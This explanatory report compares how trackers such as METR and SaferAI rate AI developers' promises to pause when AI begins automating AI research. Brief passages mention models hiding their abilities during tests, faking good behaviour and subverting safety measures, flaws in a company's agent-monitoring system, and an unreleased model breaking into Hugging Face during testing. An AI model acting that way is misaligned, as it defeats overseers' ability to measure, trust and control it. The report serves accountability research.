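# How outside trackers rated AI developers' commitments on self-improvement and pausing, 2024 to 2026

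## What developers promised and who checks

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish documents explaining how they will detect and manage catastrophic risks from those models. These documents are generally called frontier safety frameworks, though each company uses its own title, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The companies write these documents themselves and can change them. Since 2024, several outside groups, or trackers, have compared or graded the companies' promises and practices. The promise to stop or slow down when AI begins to automate AI research would be especially hard to keep.

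### How a framework works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies. METR, a research nonprofit that also tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September.

Most frameworks centre on a rule that if a model can do a certain thing, the developer must have a certain safeguard in place. The level of ability that should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt is called a capability threshold. A company sets its thresholds by working out plausible paths from an ability to a catastrophe. It then tests its models, typically before release and at intervals during training, and tries to draw out everything a model can do, because a weak test would make a dangerous model look harmless. The required safeguards usually consist of barriers against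 misuse, such as filters on what users can ask for, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone who copied them could run.

OpenAI's commitments on biological weapons depend on what a model can do. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model, whether or not it plans to release it.

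Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, set out a scheme adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One indicator measures the risk and another measures how well the controls work. When the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a set value too. If the company cannot meet that requirement, for instance because the safeguard does not exist yet, its framework should commit it to pausing development or deployment until it can. The researchers also want a safety margin in the thresholds, since dangerous abilities may appear without warning.

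Without a commitment to pause, a company that crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready has promised only to keep working on them. METR treats a halt to deployment and a halt to development as separate elements of a framework, a distinction that matters a great deal for automated research. A deployment halt keeps a model from customers, while a development halt stops the company from making the model more capable.

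### Why automated research is a special trigger

According to METR, the three threats that developers' frameworks most commonly cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. METR describes the third as models speeding up AI development by automating research at the level of a human expert. A threshold for this ability is called an AI R&D threshold, though the companies' wording varies a good deal. OpenAI, for example, calls its category "AI Self-improvement".

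The usual safeguards are poorly suited to AI R&D thresholds, which concern what a developer does with its own model, whereas biological weapons thresholds mostly concern what outsiders might do with it.

One problem with the if-then scheme is that it works only if a company has time to build the safeguard after it sees the threshold coming. Suppose that a company's models cross a new threshold every twelve months and that each new set of safeguards takes six months to build and check, which leaves six months to spare. If automated research then triples the pace, the next threshold arrives after four months and the safeguards are two months late. The company would have to pause unless the same models could help it build safeguards at least one and a half times as fast. The concern about speed therefore assumes that safeguard work speeds up less than capabilities do, which is plausible where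 safeguards depend on human review or outside audits, but is not certain. Stelling and colleagues also worry that advanced models might conceal their abilities during tests, in which case the company would learn too late that it had crossed the threshold.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, before or without public release. A model that writes code and runs experiments for its developer can speed up AI research even if no customer ever uses it. A promise to withhold the model from the public would not restrict this use, and outsiders cannot test an unreleased model as they can a product. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the scorecard website AI Lab Watch, identifies internal deployment as the setting where companies most need to prepare for models that fake good behaviour and subvert safety measures.

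A company probably also has the most to lose by stopping at this threshold. If its models have begun to improve its next models, it gives up a growing advantage by halting, and it has good reason to fear a rival that continues.

### The Seoul commitment

Most of the large developers have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, that sixteen companies had agreed to them. In the fourth paragraph of the text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies commit "in the extreme" "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard would keep its risks below the company's thresholds. Each company also agreed to set such thresholds and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

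The sentence is useful for comparing developers because it is the same for every signatory. It covers development as well as deployment, so it applies even to models that are never released outside the company. It makes no exception for what competitors do.

The commitments still have large gaps. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and the text doesn't require one for automated research. A company's approach may "evolve" as long as it publishes its reasons. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Some regulation has followed. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal deployment and to comply with it. Stelling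 and colleagues point out that the fine can reach $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework.

Four more companies joined the original sixteen signatories: Magic, NVIDIA, 01.AI and Minimax. Of the twenty, twelve published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed no framework for six others: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that Zhipu AI (by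 then called Z.ai) still had no framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Two prominent Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed.

### What a usable pledge to pause contains

A pause commitment is a developer's promise to stop training or deploying a model if the required safeguards are not ready. Under a unilateral commitment, the developer will stop regardless of what its competitors do. A competitor-contingent commitment applies only if competitors also stop, are well behind, or have comparable safeguards. The Seoul sentence, read literally, is a unilateral commitment.

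There is a serious case for making a commitment to pause contingent on what rivals do. A careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, leaving the world no safer. But if every company waits for the others, nobody stops. Each would also need to know what its rivals' unreleased models can do, which is very hard to find out.

Either kind can be too vague to act on. When Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause in 2026, the Future of Life Institute objected that the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would lift it, or who would adjudicate. Pause readiness is a way of checking for such holes. A developer is ready to pause if it has all five of these:

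1. A trigger, stated so that two people looking at the same test results would agree on whether the model has met it.
2. A required action, which specifies what stops (training, internal use, release) and how soon.
3. An authority, meaning a named person or body with the power to order the stop.
4. An outside check, through which people who do not work for the company can learn that the trigger has fired and that the company has acted.
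5. A condition for resuming.

The Seoul text states what action companies must take and implies that they may resume only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. Each company decides what triggers the action and who has the authority to take it. The provision for outside checks is weak, because companies must explain only how, "if at all", outsiders help assess the risks and the company's adherence to its framework. A real check on training would require much more information. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists, among other things, a training run's expected start and end dates, the computing power it will use, the model's expected abilities, and how the company will monitor risks during training.

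Two invented pledges show how the five parts work. The first company writes:

> Every month we test our newest model on forty research projects that each took one of our engineers a week. If it completes twenty of them unaided, and our outside auditor has not yet approved the safeguards in Annex 1, we will stop training it and switch off all internal access within 24 hours. The chief safety officer can order this alone, and the chief executive cannot overrule the order. We will tell the national AI safety institute the same day and open our training logs to its inspectors. Work resumes when the auditor approves the safeguards.

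The second company writes:

> We take the risks of self-improving AI extremely seriously. Should they become unacceptable, we may consider adjusting the pace of our work as appropriate.

The first pledge has all five parts. Its threshold is a count of twenty, which anyone can check, the company has a day to act, one officer can order the pause, inspectors can read the logs, and the auditor's approval ends the pause. The second pledge has none of these parts. It gives no measure for "unacceptable", and "may consider" requires no action, so there is no deadline. It gives nobody the power to order a pause and outsiders no way to inspect, and because it never requires a pause to start, it sets no condition for ending one. Its main defect is that nobody could ever show that the company had broken it.

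If the first pledge added the clause "unless a competitor is training a comparable model", it would still have all five parts on paper. But whether the company had to stop would then depend on what another company was doing, which neither the safety officer nor the inspectors can establish. A pledge can therefore score well on readiness and still be contingent on competitors, so the two should be asked about separately.

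A complete pledge does not guarantee a good outcome either. A threshold of twenty projects out of forty might be far too high, and the company might ignore its own rule. Readers cannot judge from the framework alone whether the company follows it.

### The four main trackers

The trackers differ most in what they look at. METR and SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, read the frameworks. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also consider what companies do.

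METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three companies. It quotes their frameworks side by side and notes which elements each one contains, but it doesn't grade them. SaferAI does give grades. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explains its first round, which scored companies out of 5 on all their public documents. SaferAI now uses percentages and grades only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, who did their study at SaferAI, say the scope is narrower because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once.

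AI Lab Watch was one person's project. Stein-Perlman described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) as unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation. He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch a year later, and admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

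The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses the widest range of sources. Its staff collect public documents, test results and news reports, and send the companies a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then assigns grades based on this evidence.

| Tracker | Who runs it | Evidence it reads | Grades? | Scale | First edition | Latest edition |
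|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies | METR | Frameworks | No | None | August 2024 | December 2025 |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | Frameworks (all public documents in the first round) | Yes | 0–100% (first round out of 5) | October 2024 | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | Public information on what companies do | Yes | 0–100% | April 2024 | September 2025 |
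| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Public documents, test results, news reports, company survey | Yes, by expert panel | A+ to F | November 2024 | July 2026 |

Some of these four trackers share sources, so when two agree about a company, they may be relying on the same evidence. For its 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and it used AI Lab Watch's record of the companies' safety research. The institute's own panel did all the scoring.

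## METR's comparison of safety policies: what they say about automated research

METR organises its ungraded comparison around nine components that recur in the companies' frameworks, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and rules for updating the document. It explains why each component matters and quotes what the companies wrote, usually with a page number. A table at the top shows which companies have which components. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it.

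METR revised its original three-company comparison in November 2024. In the March 2025 edition, METR (2025) noted how much the newcomers differed. NVIDIA and Cohere wrote mostly about risks in particular domains, while xAI and Magic relied on benchmark scores. The latest edition, dated 9 December 2025, adds passages from the EU's code of practice and California's Senate Bill 53. METR does not appear to have published a 2026 edition, so its quotations are a year old. Those from Anthropic are certainly out of date, because they come from version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR's index of the policy documents, *Published company policies*, lists version 3.1.

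### Six companies with an AI R&D threshold

Six of the twelve companies set a threshold for automated research. The table paraphrases the wording that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Company and level | What counts as crossing | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls during development, safeguards before deployment |
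| OpenAI, Critical | The model can fully automate AI research | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A safety case before external or large-scale internal deployment; security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | A safety case as above; security level 4, if the whole field adopts it |
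| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (version 2.2) | The model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (version 2.2) | The model can dramatically accelerate effective scaling, roughly the growth in computing power and efficiency combined | Stronger safeguards again |
| Microsoft, High | The model can do several days' general work alone, or nearly all coding tasks at expert level | Safeguards that bring the risk down to medium, or a pause |
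| Microsoft, Critical | The model can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the labour cost | As above, with the strictest security |
| Amazon | The model can replace human researchers and fully automate work on frontier models that pose severe risks | No deployment until safeguards are adequate |
| Magic | The model dramatically accelerates scaling or can replace high-level machine learning researchers | Safeguards, and in the worst case a delay or pause in development |

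Most of these thresholds describe a job that a model could take over from people, though the jobs differ a lot in seniority. Anthropic chose an entry-level researcher and Google chose a whole team. A developer can test for such a threshold, at least roughly, by giving the model the work. Anthropic's AI R&D-5, Google's acceleration level and part of OpenAI's Critical level instead describe the speed of progress, which a developer can measure only after the model has been working for a while.

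Google promises a safety case, meaning a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before any large-scale internal deployment of a model that has reached the acceleration level. But a model reaches that level only once Google has used it to speed up AI development substantially, which would be hard to do without first deploying it widely inside the company. The review will therefore come too late unless Google acts on a forecast that a model will reach the level. The promise still has some value because it covers internal use, while for misuse thresholds Google requires this review only before external deployment.

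Google's security rules also depend partly on its rivals. Google recommends its security level 4 for full automation of research, but says the whole field must adopt that level. It may accept a lower level if the protection matches that of other models with similar abilities.

Amazon's policy is the least suited to the danger of automated research. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that can automate frontier research until it has adequate safeguards, but METR lists no condition under which Amazon would halt development. The promise limits how Amazon uses such a model inside the company only if Amazon counts internal use as deployment.

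Magic, a small company that builds coding models, calls its capability levels illustrative and promises to develop detailed tests for them. Its policy is also one of the few that tie a halt in development to a specific score. Once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, Magic must have its dangerous-capability tests ready or stop development until they are. Anyone who knows the score can tell whether the rule applies, but the halt depends on whether the tests are ready, not on their results.

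### Six companies without one

Meta, xAI, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA set no AI R&D threshold. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risks, but the threshold covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta treats automated research as an "enabling capability", which its testers should account for when they estimate how dangerous a model could become in those areas.

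xAI and Naver do cover loss of control over AI systems, which is a related worry, but neither measures research ability. xAI's numerical limit concerns honesty: a model may lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they know when under pressure. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. G42 monitors biological threats and cyberattacks. Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and NVIDIA's list of frontier risks has no entry for automated research.

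None of these six has a threshold written for handing most of its research to AI. The EU's code of practice fills part of this gap for companies that have signed it. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control, and the code lists AI systems that autonomously create or improve other AI systems as a possible source of that risk. They may continue development only if they judge their risks acceptable.

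### Conditions for halting

Set beside the thresholds, METR's findings on the two kinds of halt look like this:

| Company | AI R&D threshold | Would halt deployment | Would halt development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
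| G42 | No | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Five companies, fewer than half of those compared, have both an AI R&D threshold and a condition for halting development. Even this count is generous, because METR marks a component as present if a framework contains any language about it.

Microsoft states plainly that if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices catch up. NVIDIA gets the same mark for mentioning "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but does not say when a pause would be necessary. Google also gets it, although it only gives examples of when it would consider further development acceptable and leaves readers to infer that it would otherwise stop.

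Anthropic's version 2.2 was the most detailed. It applied to any model that needed a tier of safeguards called ASL-3, which included security meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers from stealing the weights. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place immediately, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready. The company promised to rehearse such a pause.

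The OpenAI passage that METR quotes on halting deployment lets an internal advisory group find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 update to OpenAI's policy also left open the possibility of releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

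### OpenAI's framework in December 2026

OpenAI has crossed the lower of its two AI R&D thresholds. On 17 November, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its newest models. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally that meets the High level for AI self-improvement. This leaves open whether an unreleased model met it earlier. OpenAI's rules require safeguards at the High level, not a halt, so it could release the model. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, credited OpenAI for admitting the result but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most".

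The levels come from the version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 and now plans to change. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI committed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

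No finished replacement seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Such a rule would be a real addition because it would apply without anyone first having to show that a model had crossed a threshold. However, OpenAI described its proposals as initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a separate document about compliance with Californian and European law, and the company continues to use the Preparedness Framework alongside it. The April 2025 wording on self-improvement therefore still appears to be in force.

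Under that wording, once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified any. The company would decide for itself what was adequate, so the halt could be short. OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in cybersecurity, to Astra, and the designation did not keep the model from the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes the stronger safeguards the company used in preparing the model for release.

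A long halt over self-improvement would also conflict with OpenAI's plans. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, also from September, lists building an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's goals. The company is therefore working towards something very close to the event at which it has promised to stop. The same goal includes finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop, and OpenAI might argue that their involvement meant its research was not fully automated.

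### The Critical test in numbers

OpenAI says a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it meets either of two criteria. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", with no numerical threshold. The second, a lagging indicator, is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the pace must last "sustainably for several months".

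The Critical pace is one generation every four weeks, or thirteen a year. That is five times the implied 2024 pace of one every twenty weeks, or 2.6 a year. If "several months" means three generations in a row and the speed-up starts on 1 January, OpenAI does not meet the test until it completes the third generation on 26 March. By then it has made as much progress in twelve weeks as it would have made in sixty weeks, or nearly fourteen months, at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means six months, the halt begins after two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace.

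A somewhat smaller speed-up would never count, however long it lasted. If OpenAI produced a new generation every five weeks, it would be moving at four times its 2024 pace and completing about ten generations a year, but it would still be below the threshold. Only the leading indicator could then trigger the halt, and OpenAI has not published a test for "superhuman".

An outsider who wanted to check the lagging indicator would first need to know the baseline, meaning which 2024 models OpenAI counts as generations and when it finished them. The threshold would depend on the dates used. It would be just under three weeks if the company measured fourteen weeks between finished training runs, but six weeks if it measured thirty weeks between public releases. The outsider would also need an agreed scale for judging whether a new model is as far ahead of its predecessor as o3 was of o1. The completion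 dates would have to include unreleased models, since a company moving this fast might not release every generation.

The cause of a speed-up is harder to establish than its size. Under OpenAI's definition, the model has to cause the improvement. If the company doubled its computing power in the same quarter, some of the speed-up would come from the extra chips. To separate the model's contribution from that of the chips, an outsider would need records of the computing power behind each generation and an estimate of how fast the staff would have progressed with the same chips and no AI help.

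The ratio of agent work to human work at OpenAI is a poor guide to how close the company is to the Critical level. OpenAI says its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If the two kinds of work were interchangeable, OpenAI would have four times the research labour that its staff supply alone. But research also involves waiting for experiments to run. Suppose a project used to take four weeks of labour and four weeks of waiting. With four times the labour, it would take one week of labour and the same four weeks of waiting, so progress would be 1.6 times as fast. Even unlimited labour could only double the speed. To go five times as fast, the company would have to cut the whole project, including the waiting, to about a week and a half.

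Some outsiders now have better access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess it from the inside. The stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not the pace of research. Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The wording METR quotes does not guarantee that the state would receive the dates and computing records needed for the Critical test.

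### What the comparison can settle, and METR's own position

METR quotes the companies' own words, so readers can check its counts and disagree with them, and the entries for NVIDIA and Google give them reason to. The quotations also record what a company had promised on a given date, which makes it harder for the company to weaken a promise unnoticed. They are enough to refute a claim that every leading developer has committed to stop when AI automates AI research.

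METR's comparison cannot show whether a threshold is in the right place. It puts Anthropic's threshold, automating the work of an entry-level researcher, under the same heading as Amazon's, fully automating frontier research, though a model might reach the first long before the second. The comparison also covers only the frameworks, not whether developers follow them.

METR has some reason to want safety policies to look successful, and some reason not to offend companies whose cooperation it needs. It originated the idea of these policies, has written example drafts, and offers support to companies that are exploring their own. It has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. All five have given it free access to models, and all five appear in the comparison.

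METR works with the companies whose policies it compares, but quoting them directly limits the harm this could do, because METR chooses only which passages to print and what to count as present. Working with the companies also hasn't stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings. In March 2026 it reported several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. However, METR publishes such findings in separate reviews, so someone who reads only the comparison will learn what the companies promised but very little of what METR has seen them do.

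## SaferAI's ratings and their test for a policy of halting development

SaferAI grades how fully and firmly a company's framework states a condition for halting development, whereas METR records only whether the framework contains one. SaferAI includes this grade in an overall percentage for the framework. No company gets more than 50% for its policy on halting. The grade has so little weight in the overall percentage that a company could perfect its policy or delete it and barely change its ranking.

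### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which makes 780 separate scores. They took the criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal, which adapted risk management from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Under that approach, a company decides how much risk it will accept, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. It then works back to the measurements and controls it needs to stay below that level. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

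- Risk identification covers which dangers the company looks for, how it searches for new ones, and whether it has worked out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and the thresholds it sets. The criterion on halting development belongs here.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and the company's checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

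Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions a subject gets 0%. A score of 25% means the company shows some sign of having thought about how to address the subject, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means an exemplary approach.

SaferAI gives a company more credit for writing "we will" than "we may consider", because its researchers think a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arrives, which is hard if the company has kept its options open. xAI lost marks because its commitments became less firm. Its draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. The August version dropped the commitment to outside testing and changed the other promise to "we may notify".

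One researcher gave the first scores in three of the groups, and a second did so for governance. Two more then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. This process should catch careless mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often two people working separately would give the same score, because the reviewers started from existing scores. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind each score, more than 100,000 words in all, so readers can redo any of the scoring themselves.

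### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In SaferAI's first round of ratings, in October 2024, a grade above 4 out of 5 counted as strong risk management. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that every company was still far from that grade. The second round, released on 17 July 2025, used percentages. Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) noted that even companies that emphasize safety, such as Anthropic, scored poorly.

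The paper by Stelling and colleagues, revised in 2026, has almost the same scores for these companies: 34% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 21% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 16% for xAI. The median score for the twelve companies is 18%, and Cohere has the lowest at 8%. The researchers call their criteria aspirational because the criteria describe industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and low scores were to be expected in a young field.

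The paper therefore also calculates that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best-graded provision on every criterion. Parts of the paper still give an older figure of 51%. That figure uses 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, the highest total any single company achieved in that group, whereas combining the best provisions gives 39%.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, but by then SaferAI had switched to grading only their frameworks. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Graders could credit such work under the old rules, but Anthropic gets 0% for it under the new ones because its framework does not commit the company to doing it again.

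The companies had also weakened some of their promises. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relaxed its security requirements for insiders working for a foreign state. It had also dropped an earlier passage about planning for a pause in scaling. Keeping that passage would have raised its score, although version 2.2 of its policy still promised procedures for pausing training in an incident. Google had made some of its safeguards depend on adoption by the whole industry and removed its fixed schedule for testing models. The total scores alone don't show how much of the fall came from these changes and how much came from the narrower evidence.

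An unchanged total score can be just as misleading. Google DeepMind scored 20% in both July 2025 and the later paper, but it published a new version of its framework in between. The researchers list five changes in that version that lowered its scores on particular criteria, so its scores on other criteria presumably rose.

The ratings have a later edition, dated July 2026, but the paper's detailed reasoning covers only version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The researchers note that version 3, from February 2026, removed Anthropic's unilateral pause commitments, but they did not grade that version.

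### The criterion for halting development

SaferAI's criterion 2.2.4 is a policy to put development on hold. For full marks, a company must do three things:

1. Commit to pausing development, deployment or both whenever it cannot show that its safeguards are as strong as a model's abilities require, and to resuming only when they are.
2. Explain how it would pause development before the risk became unacceptable, or give a credible plan for working this out.
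3. Explain how it would withdraw a model that is already in use.

The test is demanding in that a company has to show that its safeguards are adequate, so an inconclusive result would also require a pause. But a company can earn marks by promising to stop either development or deployment. This leniency may explain why Amazon gets 25%, although METR found no condition under which Amazon would halt development.

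The table below gives each company's score on the criterion, its overall score, and whether METR found an AI R&D threshold in its framework.

| Company | Policy on halting | Overall score | AI R&D threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 50% | 34% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 50% | 33% | Yes |
| Meta | 50% | 21% | No |
| xAI | 50% | 16% | No |
| G42 | 25% | 24% | No |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% | Yes |
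| Amazon | 25% | 18% | Yes |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 16% | No |
| Magic | 25% | 11% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 20% | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | No |
| Cohere | 0% | 8% | No |

The four top-rated companies lost marks for different reasons. OpenAI does not explain how it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause training, but for deployed models it promised only to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort.

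Meta's trigger for halting development is a problem because it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already carry out the same cyberattack, Meta's model would not meet that condition and Meta could continue developing it.

xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". It is hard to see why this deserves 50%. The sentence uses "may", which SaferAI's own rules mark down, and it seems to concern a running system more than the training of the next one. Microsoft's plain promise to pause, by contrast, gets only 25%. SaferAI's complaint about Microsoft is that the threshold for pausing is vague, but "material and unjustifiable" is no clearer. The researchers acknowledge that the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp and that reasonable graders might disagree. Here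 a reasonable grader might well have put the two companies the other way round.

The appendix also describes Meta as the only company with both a clear commitment to halt and a clear process for deciding when to do so, which is hard to reconcile with a four-way tie.

Google DeepMind's 10% is easier to understand, because Google only implies that it would halt development. Cohere sets no thresholds, so nothing in its framework could trigger a halt.

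Even the best existing commitment to halt development is incomplete, scoring only 50%. The hypothetical company that scores 54% overall by copying its peers would get the same 50% on halting, because the calculation takes the highest single score for each criterion. It could probably score higher by combining OpenAI's firm commitment to halt, Anthropic's provisions for withdrawing a model, and Meta's decision process, and leaving out the word "uniquely".

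### When a competitor's conduct changes the requirement

A clause elsewhere in the framework can also weaken a promise to halt. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had built a model with the same dangerous abilities and without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

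If Anthropic had built a model that needed more security than it could yet provide, its promise to halt would have required it to pause training. If a competitor then trained a similar model with poor security, Anthropic could have lowered its own security requirement to the level it had already reached and resumed training without violating its policy. In practice, the pause commitment therefore depended on what competitors did, although the passage about pausing did not mention them.

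OpenAI has a similar clause. SaferAI penalises such clauses mainly under another criterion, which assesses whether the company has shown that its safeguards keep the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic scores 10% on that criterion and OpenAI 25%. Meta loses marks under the criterion on halting because its threshold itself includes a comparison with competitors. A reader who looks only at the halting criterion will therefore see Meta's dependence on its rivals but miss Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

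Stelling and colleagues worry that these clauses could weaken standards across the industry, since each company that relaxes its safeguards lowers the baseline for the rest. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replied that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Both concerns are reasonable, but a company that wants the exception could at least say what evidence about a competitor would justify using it and who would check that evidence.

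The companies also have an argument for loose wording in general. If frameworks exist mainly to help developers learn how to manage new risks, rigid promises written too early could distort their judgment. The researchers accept that flexibility may suit this purpose and conclude that current frameworks serve it better than they serve outside accountability. The argument is weaker for a decision to halt than for the design of a test, because a company will face that decision when stopping is most expensive, and that is a bad time to work out what its promise meant.

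### What the scores reveal about automated research

SaferAI gives no separate mark for halting when AI automates research. Its criterion covers all the risks in a framework together, so a company can score well with a promise to halt that applies only to weapons and cyberattacks. Four companies have the top mark, but only OpenAI's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also set a threshold for automated research. Meta and xAI have no such threshold, and SaferAI criticises xAI for leaving out automated research without explaining why.

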